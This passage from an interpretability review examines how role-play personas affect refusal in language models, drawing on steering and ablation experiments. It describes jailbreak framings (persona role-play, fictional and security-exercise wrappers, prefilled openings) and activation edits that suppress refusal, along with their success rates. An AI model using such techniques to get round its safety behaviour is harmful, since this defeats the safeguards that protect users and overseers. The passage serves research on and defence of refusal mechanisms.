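A narrower edit avoided this side effect. In Llama, the researchers ran a prompt without the scenario and copied the outputs of three attention heads into a run of the same prompt with the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56 points, while refusal of benign requests changed by less than half a point. But most replies to benign requests were already poor before the edit, so the small change in refusals is weak evidence that the edit is harmless. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the heads act through the contrast they had measured or in some other way.

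### The test that is still missing

Repair shows that the direction can cause a refusal in role-play, but not that refusals which happen there without any editing depend on it. Suppose a model playing a pirate can refuse either through the shared direction or through whatever leads it to predict that this particular pirate would say no. Adding the direction would make the model refuse, but removing it would leave the second way of refusing intact.

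The key experiment would therefore be to remove the direction from a model that still refuses while playing a role. If the refusals stop, they depended on the direction, as the model-wide and gated hypotheses both predict. If the model keeps refusing in character, that would favour the per-character hypothesis, although a backup mechanism could produce the same result. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

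The closest evidence comes from another set of swaps that Chowdhury and colleagues made in Llama. They started with prompts that had only part of the security wrapper, which Llama refused more often than prompts with the full wrapper. They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP module at the assistant-start tokens with its output under the full wrapper. Refusals fell by 22–29 points for prompts with the persona and instructions, and by 17–31 points for prompts with the persona and scenario.

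Some refusals made under a persona therefore depend on activations at the assistant-start tokens, where one would expect the refusal direction to act. But the swap replaces the module's entire output, and the refusal direction may be only a small part of that. The swap could also bring in the missing part of the wrapper, which would suppress refusal in some other way.

Small models rarely refuse inside these wrappers, so there are few refusals to remove. Llama 3.1 70B would be a better subject because it still refused 65% of the AdvBench requests inside the security wrapper, down from 95%. Its scores also followed the familiar pattern. Averaged over all layers, 0.17 of the contrast survived at the assistant-start tokens when it kept refusing, and 0.07 when it switched to a harmful answer. The corresponding scores at the request were 0.78 and 0.74. Researchers could remove the direction while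 the model answers the requests it still refused, then read the replies. They would learn much more about role-play by running the same test with a villain, and with a character who has good reason to decline, than by running another test with an analyst.

### Role-play in models without attention

All of these models are transformers, which use attention to move information between tokens. State-space models instead carry a running summary of the text and update it one token at a time. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (September 2026), Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether refusal works the same way in Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter state-space model, and in several other designs.

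Llama's refusal direction also affects refusal in Falcon-Mamba after a rotation fitted to map Llama's activations onto Falcon-Mamba's. Removing the rotated direction from Falcon-Mamba raised its rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 10.5% to 44%, about as much as removing its own refusal direction did. Removing a random direction rotated the same way had no such effect. The two models therefore seem to represent refusal in much the same way, even though they process text differently.

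The researchers then used the direction as a defence. They ran a detector on each prompt and, if it flagged the prompt as harmful, added Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction throughout the reply. They tested this with 200 harmful requests and three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictating the reply's opening words | 98.0 | 5.0 |
| Fictional framing | 87.0 | 16.5 |
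| Persona role-play | 81.5 | 30.0 |

The direction can therefore cause refusal in role-play in a second kind of model, and with prompts closer to fiction than the professional wrappers. It was least effective against the persona. Of the 200 edited replies in role-play, 169 opened with something like a refusal, compared with 13 before the edit. In 28 replies, the model then clearly went back to helping while the edit was still active. Bosco and Srinivasan think the prompt keeps bringing the model back into character as it writes.

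The *persona component* is the average change that the role-play text makes to the activations on harmful requests. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba and −0.49 in the recurrent model RWKV-6, so the two are distinct and point in partly opposite directions. In single-layer edits to Falcon-Mamba, removing the persona component left the rate of harmful answers at 79.5%, adding the refusal direction lowered it to 38%, and doing both lowered it to 17.5%. The persona component therefore has an effect of its own, but mostly when something else is pushing the model to refuse. This may not be a general rule, because the combined edit didn't work in RWKV-6 or in Zamba2, which mixes recurrent and attention layers.

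The transformers behaved differently. In the residual streams of Llama and Mistral, the persona component had a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.8 with the refusal direction, so role-play moved harmful requests towards refusal. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of what Chowdhury and colleagues found. This one measured how far a role-play wrapper moves harmful requests, while theirs measured the gap between harmful and benign requests inside the wrapper. If the model represents role-play text itself as suspicious, the wrapper could push both kinds of request in the harmful direction and still narrow the gap.

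There is some evidence that role-play strengthens the refusal signal. A detector that Bosco and Srinivasan trained on plain prompts fired on every benign request once they put it inside a jailbreak template, in both transformers. But a stronger refusal signal should have made the models refuse more, and they didn't. The direction estimated in the residual stream may not have been a good refusal direction, since adding it tended to produce garbled text. When the researchers measured what the attention layers write into the stream, instead of the stream itself, the persona component and the refusal direction were almost perpendicular.

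Their Mistral results suggest that adding the refusal direction isn't always enough to make a model refuse in a role, which also limits how far one can generalise from cases where it restored refusals. In one test, adding the direction during role-play raised harmful answers from 63.5% to 78%. Against a different attack, built around an amoral adviser, it lowered them only from 97% to 77%. Removing the persona component as well brought them down to 5%, but that figure comes from a single run.

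Bosco and Srinivasan, like Chowdhury and colleagues, removed the refusal direction only on plain requests, so neither study shows whether refusals in role-play depend on that direction.

### Characters who decline questions

The role-play discussed so far has mostly been a way to get harmful answers, but a character can also have its own reasons to refuse, such as not knowing what a question is about. If someone asks a model playing Gandalf who killed Harry Potter's parents, it should reply that he has never heard of them. *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2025) studies how well models do this and whether a direction in the activations could improve it.

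They wrote four kinds of questions that a character shouldn't simply answer. Some came from another fictional world, some contradicted the prompt's description of the character, some contained a false claim about the story, and some were about an event at which the character wasn't present. GPT-4o graded each reply from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, including whether it declined properly and whether it kept the character's style, personality and background.

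Models handled questions from another world almost perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.97, which it could hardly have done by dropping the role, because that would have lost it points for style and personality. This is good evidence that a model can decline in a voice other than the Assistant's. The same model scored only 0.88 on questions about events the character hadn't witnessed. A classifier trained on its activations also had trouble separating these questions from ordinary ones, so the model may often fail to detect that the character wouldn't know the answer.

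For each character, Liu and colleagues then averaged the difference in activations between questions the character should decline and questions it should answer. They dropped the coordinates that varied most to get a "rejection direction", which they added to the model's activations whenever the activations for a new question already resembled it. The average score across four models rose from 1.44 to 1.54, and replies to ordinary questions barely changed. Scores from five human raters for Llama 3 8B rose less, from 1.53 to 1.57.

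This is the closest thing to a refusal direction computed from a character's own refusals, but it doesn't test the three hypotheses. The prompt told the model to refuse questions beyond the character's knowledge, so the refusals could reflect ordinary instruction following. They also concerned knowledge rather than harm. Son and colleagues found that these two kinds of refusal overlap considerably when the model acts as the Assistant, but nobody has shown that they do when it plays Gandalf. The researchers also only added their direction, and didn't remove it or compare it with one computed from harmful requests.

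Comparing Gandalf's rejection direction with the Assistant's refusal direction would be fairly easy. A high cosine similarity would suggest that characters share some of the mechanism for refusing. The comparison would need careful controls, though, because a question about Harry Potter differs from one about Frodo in its subject as well as in whether Gandalf should answer it. Part of the rejection direction may simply represent Harry Potter as a topic.

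### Refusal over a hundred rounds

Real role-play can go on for hours, and a character may refuse differently by the end. *Persistent Personas*, published in December 2025, tracked refusals over conversations of more than 100 rounds. It tested seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the office manager Michael Scott.

The study used two kinds of conversation. In one, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes. In the other, the user asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and added a harmful or harmless test question at the end, so they could ask the same questions after different amounts of role-play without generating a new conversation each time.

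As the models with a persona refused more of the harmful questions, they also stayed in character less. Their text became less distinctive and contained more phrases typical of an AI assistant. Larger models stayed in character better, but the decline was still measurable in the largest.

The paper's examples show whether the character or the assistant is refusing. When asked how to cause someone the most pain, Gemma 3 27B first answered as Lestat, but after 102 rounds in that role it declined in the standard language of a chat model. In a similar conversation, it refused a question about crack cocaine by describing itself as a "safe and helpful AI assistant". Gemini, playing the teenager Juno MacGuff, stayed in character when refusing a harmless request for Minnie Mouse's address, saying she was "not some Disney character's personal assistant". When asked how to "snipe" a politician, a model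 playing Michael Scott took it to mean exposing the politician's failings and gave advice on that.

In these examples, the refusals of harmful questions sound like the Assistant, while the clearest refusal by a character is about a cartoon mouse. The researchers picked the examples to illustrate differences, so the examples don't show how common each kind of refusal is. The reported refusal rates combine both kinds, and separate rates for the Assistant and for characters would be more informative here.

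The per-character hypothesis predicts the overall trend if long conversations return the model to the Assistant persona. The gated hypothesis also predicts it, since a weaker persona would suppress a shared refusal signal less. The study measured only text, so it can't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

Refusals of harmless questions increased only in the interviews, yet the characters faded more in the conversations about recipes and travel. If the return of the Assistant were the only cause, refusals should have increased more in the recipe and travel conversations. Questions about who the speaker is may themselves make a model more cautious, whichever character is answering.

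## Whether persona acts before or after the decision to refuse

If the current persona controls a shared refusal mechanism, as the gated hypothesis holds, it could affect the computation at different points. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) divides refusal into three stages. In the early and middle layers, the model determines from the prompt whether to refuse. It then writes the result into the residual stream along the refusal direction. If that signal is strong, later layers produce a refusal.

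A persona could act on the first stage by making the request seem less harmful, so that the refusal signal never forms. Or it could act on the last stage, so that the signal forms as usual but doesn't reach the output. In the toy model, harmful requests average 4 on the first coordinate, and the model refuses above 2.5. An early effect would lower that average to perhaps 2, while a late effect would leave it at 4 and raise the threshold to 5.

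A persona could stop a model from refusing by weakening the refusal signal early, or something in later layers could block the signal. The reply is the same in both cases, so researchers have to edit the model at different layers to tell them apart. Restoring the signal in the middle layers should bring refusals back in the first case but have much less effect in the second.

### Steering towards compliance

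Zhong and Li tried this in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026). They used 313 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28.

To get a vector for a "compliant" persona, they wrote eight system prompts that told the model to answer everything fully and eight that told it to withhold, deflect or refuse. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token of the prompt. They added this vector at layer 20, and in some runs they also added the refusal direction or removed the persona vector at a chosen layer. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused.

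| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Same, with persona vector removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Same, with persona vector removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
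| Same, with persona vector removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Same, with persona vector removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Restoring the refusal direction worked in late layers but not in early ones, and removing the persona vector worked best at layers 20 and 22. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks refusal after the model has computed it, when the model is about to express it.

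### What the layer results support

Some of these results follow from the design. Removing the vector at layer 18 could hardly have helped, because the researchers hadn't added it yet. Removing it at layer 20 cancels the addition exactly. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the original activation and $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ is the added vector, then

$$(\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) - \langle \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}, \hat{\mathbf{v}} \rangle\,\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{x} - \langle \mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{v}} \rangle\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

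and $\alpha$ has disappeared from the right-hand side. The 96.8% therefore mostly confirms that undoing an edit undoes its effect. It also shows that Llama doesn't need its natural component along this vector at layer 20 in order to refuse.

The result at layer 22 is more informative because two more layers had by then processed the added vector and could have turned it into something the removal would miss. Llama still refused 85.9% of the prompts, so most of the suppression must happen after layer 22. Removing the vector at layer 24 restored only about half of the refusals, which suggests that much of the suppression happens between layers 22 and 24. A random direction had no such effect. This is good evidence that a vector present in the late layers can stop a refusal the model would otherwise have given.

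The vector was absent from the first 19 layers, so it couldn't have changed how they processed the request. A persona described in a prompt is present from the first layer, and this experiment can't show whether it affects the model's judgement before layer 20. The result therefore isn't evidence that personas normally act at layer 20 or later.

The comparison between early and late restoration is weaker than it looks, because adding the refusal direction at layer 14 seems to have damaged the output. Llama Guard, the safety classifier, flagged 98.1% of Llama's replies in that condition as unsafe. But the replies averaged only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much harmful information they provided, so they weren't ordinary compliance.

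A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Llama refused 85.9% of the prompts with the persona vector removed at layer 22, but only 31.9% when the refusal direction was also added at layer 14. The early addition was reducing refusals by itself. In Qwen, the refusal rate fell much less, from 75.7% to 69.3%. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may cause a separate failure, and they base their main claim on the removal results.

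Under the persona vector, 42.2% of Llama's replies were harmful and 56.2% were what Zhong and Li call "degenerate", meaning neither a stock refusal nor harmful. They describe these replies as typically incoherent or off-topic. If most were incoherent, the vector made Llama incoherent at least as often as it made Llama comply.

The "degenerate" category probably includes more than incoherent replies. Without any edit, 25.9% of Qwen's replies fell into it, and an unedited model is unlikely to be incoherent that often. Both models also gave coherent replies to all 50 harmless prompts under the same steering. Some "degenerate" replies may be harmless answers, or refusals in words that the phrase search missed. So the fall from 97.4% to 1.6% overstates how often steering turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

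The biggest obstacle to applying these results to role-play is that the persona is little more than an instruction to answer, without the motives or way of speaking that a villain has. Half of the prompts used to make the vector told the model to evade or refuse, so subtracting them built opposition to refusal into the vector. Zhong and Li also made vectors for eight other traits, including "evil" and "nurturing", and found that these changed how hostile or emotionally attentive the model sounded. But they ran the refusal tests only with the compliant vector, and not with the "evil" one, which would have been closer to a fictional character.

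### What the angles mean

At layer 20, Zhong and Li also measured the angles between the vectors, including the Assistant Axis, which they rebuilt from the default Assistant and 88 role-played traits.

| Pair | Cosine in Llama | Cosine in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.12 | −0.06 |

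These cosines are small, but larger than those with a random direction, which stayed below 0.05 in absolute value. Zhong and Li therefore argue that the persona vector can't suppress refusal by directly cancelling the refusal signal, because a vector that did so would point the opposite way.

That doesn't follow from the angle alone, because a long vector can cancel much of the refusal component even if it overlaps only slightly with the refusal direction. In the toy model, a vector of length 15 that has a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction lowers the first coordinate by 3, which takes the harmful average from 4 to 1, the value for harmless requests. We can't tell from the published lengths whether this happened, because the refusal direction is reported only after being scaled to length 1. A better test would add only the part of the persona vector perpendicular to the refusal direction.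 If refusals still collapsed, direct cancellation couldn't be the cause.

The small cosine between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis is also only weak evidence against the per-character hypothesis. The refusal direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and the model is the Assistant for both. Subtracting one average from the other removes most of what the Assistant contributes to both, so the two directions could be nearly perpendicular even if only the Assistant refused.

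Two vectors can have similar effects on a model's behavior even when they point in very different directions. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles achieved 68–98% of the effect of a vector built to reduce sycophancy, although their cosine similarity to it never exceeded 0.17 in absolute value. The paper concludes that the vectors are geometrically separate, but this doesn't establish that they work through different mechanisms.

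Bosco and Srinivasan found with role-play text that the angle between the persona and refusal directions also depends on where in the model it is measured. The combined edit protected Mistral when it used directions from the output of the attention layers, but the same pair of edits in the residual stream left the model giving harmful answers to every request. They explain that where the two directions overlap, removing the persona also removes the push towards refusal.

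### Features that feed the refusal signal

The evidence for an earlier effect starts with how the refusal signal forms. Lee, Breck and Arditi studied this in Gemma 2 2B, whose refusal direction they took from layer 15. They asked which features at layer 5 would most increase the later projection onto that direction. The answer comes from a gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in one quantity alters another:

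$$\mathbf{g} = \frac{\partial \langle \mathbf{x}^{(15)}, \hat{\mathbf{r}} \rangle}{\partial \mathbf{x}^{(5)}}$$

A feature should push the model towards refusal if its vector has a large positive dot product with $\mathbf{g}$, and away from refusal if the dot product is large and negative.

They applied this to three harmless requests they had written to be borderline. For the request asking for a strategy for hugging a person, the features that pushed hardest towards refusal concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while features for social gestures and farewells pushed the other way. When they added the sexual-content feature to the prompt's activations, Gemma refused and said it would not produce explicit material. For another request, about getting a client to pay for a service, adding a feature for scams made the model decline to explain how to scam people.

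The edit left the request unchanged but altered how the model interpreted it, and the model then refused. The reasons in the replies are only circumstantial evidence for this, as a commenter on the post pointed out, because a model that has begun to refuse may make up a reason. The gradient avoids that problem, and randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal projection.

This was a two-week project with three hand-written prompts and an arbitrarily chosen layer. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) offer broader support in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They identified features that causally affect refusal in two chat models and checked them on several sets of harmful requests.

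Neither study tested personas. But if features that represent a request's meaning control the refusal signal, a story or character that changes those features could act before the signal forms and make it weaker.

### Who the model takes the user to be

Experiments on the user's identity come closer to testing this. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied the *user persona*, the model's representation of the person it is talking to. They built vectors for personas such as curious, altruistic, selfish and power-seeking users, and added or subtracted them at layer 13 of the 40 layers in Llama 2 13B. The model refused all the requests in their original blunt wording, so the researchers had another model rephrase them less obviously.

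Llama answered 39% of 100 such requests without any edit. Subtracting the vector for a selfish user raised this to 52%, while subtracting a refusal vector raised it only to about 42%. That refusal vector came from yes-or-no questions about whether to respond, not from harmful and harmless requests, so we can infer little from its small effect about the direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

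To see what the edit had changed, the researchers copied activations from the edited run into a second prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. For a request about making a loud noise with household items, the model now described a fun project that would help the user relax. It also gave more probability to the user's motives being "good" rather than "bad" when the researchers subtracted the selfish-user vector than when they added it.

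This supports an early effect, since the model's interpretation of the request had changed by layer 13. It doesn't prove that the new interpretation caused the extra answers, because one edit produced both. The selfish-user vector had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the refusal vector, so subtracting it might also have weakened refusal directly. But that can't explain the whole effect, since subtracting the refusal vector itself had a smaller one. The two vectors are probably similar partly because all these vectors came from yes-or-no questions. In the early layers, even the vectors for refusing and for fulfilling a request had a very high cosine similarity.

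*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides a model's representation of the user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that each occupies a small group of directions instead of a single one. A prompt's position along these directions predicts whether the model will refuse it, but this could be simply because a harmful request is itself evidence of bad intent.

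*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a stronger test that keeps the request fixed. Shifting only the model's representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign cut refusals on StrongREJECT from 98% to 62%. Changing unrelated attributes of the user didn't. Intent is part of what makes a request harmful, so the shift probably affected the model's judgement of the request, although a late gate could also respond to intent. The refusal rate levelled off with the model still refusing most of the requests, even when it represented the user as benign.

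The same thing can happen without any editing. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that remember personal details about their users. When the model had no memories of a user, harmful requests phrased to suit that user's background succeeded about as often as ordinary ones, but their success rate rose sharply once it had those memories. The paper attributes this to the memories making the user's intent look legitimate. On that explanation, the memories again change how the model interprets the request.

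These results concern user personas rather than characters that the model plays, so they apply to role-play only indirectly. But many role-play prompts describe both sides of the conversation. For example, a prompt that casts the model as an analyst in a security exercise also implies that the user is a colleague with a professional reason to ask. Some of the apparent effect of the model's character may come from what the prompt implies about the user.

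### Personas that strengthen refusal

The Safety Monitor persona in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* by Hu, Rostami and Thomason (March 2026) made the model refuse more often, which is harder to explain by distraction or irrelevant text than a drop in refusals would be. On JailbreakBench, refusals rose from 42 to 56 out of only 79 prompts, a gain of nearly 18 percentage points. A minimal version of the persona, which just told the model that it was a safety monitor, added 7 refusals, few enough that the increase could be due to chance.

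A persona's traits affected refusal more than its mere presence. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average refusal rate across all 12 personas was within about 3 percentage points of the rate with the default system prompt on each of three safety benchmarks. The effect also varied between models. On JailbreakBench, the matched persona raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 19.0% to 29.1% but left Mistral 7B's unchanged at 68.4%.

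The longer description tells the monitor to consider both the content of a request and the intent behind it, and to keep firm boundaries. The first instruction could make the model judge requests more harshly, and the second could make it more likely to refuse on the same judgement. Both effects would raise the refusal rate, so refusal rates can't distinguish them.

Two models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 refused almost nothing, whatever the persona. Hu and colleagues conclude that this training erased the models' safety behaviour, and that a persona can only amplify what training leaves in place. If so, the result would support a shared mechanism, because a safety monitor persona with its own way of refusing should still have refused. However, they cut every reply off at 256 tokens. A reasoning model can easily use that many before it starts its answer, so the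 test may have missed later refusals.

Other personas have changed refusal in ways that have little to do with their morals. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments with language models, including one about favouritism between groups. Both personas it tested sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. Each included personality traits, so it isn't clear whether a name alone would have had the same effect.

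*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that refusals of harmless requests depended most on the choice of model, but some demographic personas also made them more likely. A "Black" persona multiplied the odds of refusal by about 14 relative to the reference category, and a "White" one by about 9. Because both personas raised the odds, it is more likely that mentioning race makes the task look sensitive than that the model is acting out the character's scruples. The persona would then be acting before the decision to refuse.

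### How both orders can hold

Persona could have both an early and a late effect, since the two involve different layers. The user-persona experiments mostly support an early effect, and the compliant vector shows that a late one is possible. The Safety Monitor results fit either.

Ordinary role-play seems to fall between the two, since the contrast Chowdhury and colleagues measured is present at the request but fades by the assistant-start tokens. A late gate could explain some of the fading, because most of their scores come from the last quarter of the layers. But a purely late effect is less likely given their scores for Llama 3.1 70B, which are averaged over all the layers and are still very low at the assistant-start tokens.

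Small effects at both stages could also combine into a large one. In the toy model, suppose a scenario lowers the refusal signal from 4 to 3, and a persona raises the threshold from 2.5 to 3.5. Either change alone leaves the signal above the threshold, so the model still refuses. With both changes, the signal of 3 is below the threshold of 3.5, so the model complies. The persona and the scenario interacted in this way in the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues. But two early effects could produce the same pattern, so the interaction doesn't show that a late gate was involved.

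To test whether the persona acts before or after the decision to refuse, researchers could use an ordinary prompt to have a model play a villain, then track the refusal signal through the layers at the assistant-start tokens. If the signal is already weak when it first forms, the role-play acted early. If it forms at its usual strength and the model complies anyway, something later is blocking it. Removing the villain's persona vector from only the early layers, and then from only the late ones, would provide a causal test. Zhong and Li's removal experiment would be much more informative if done this way, because the persona would come from the prompt and could act at any layer.
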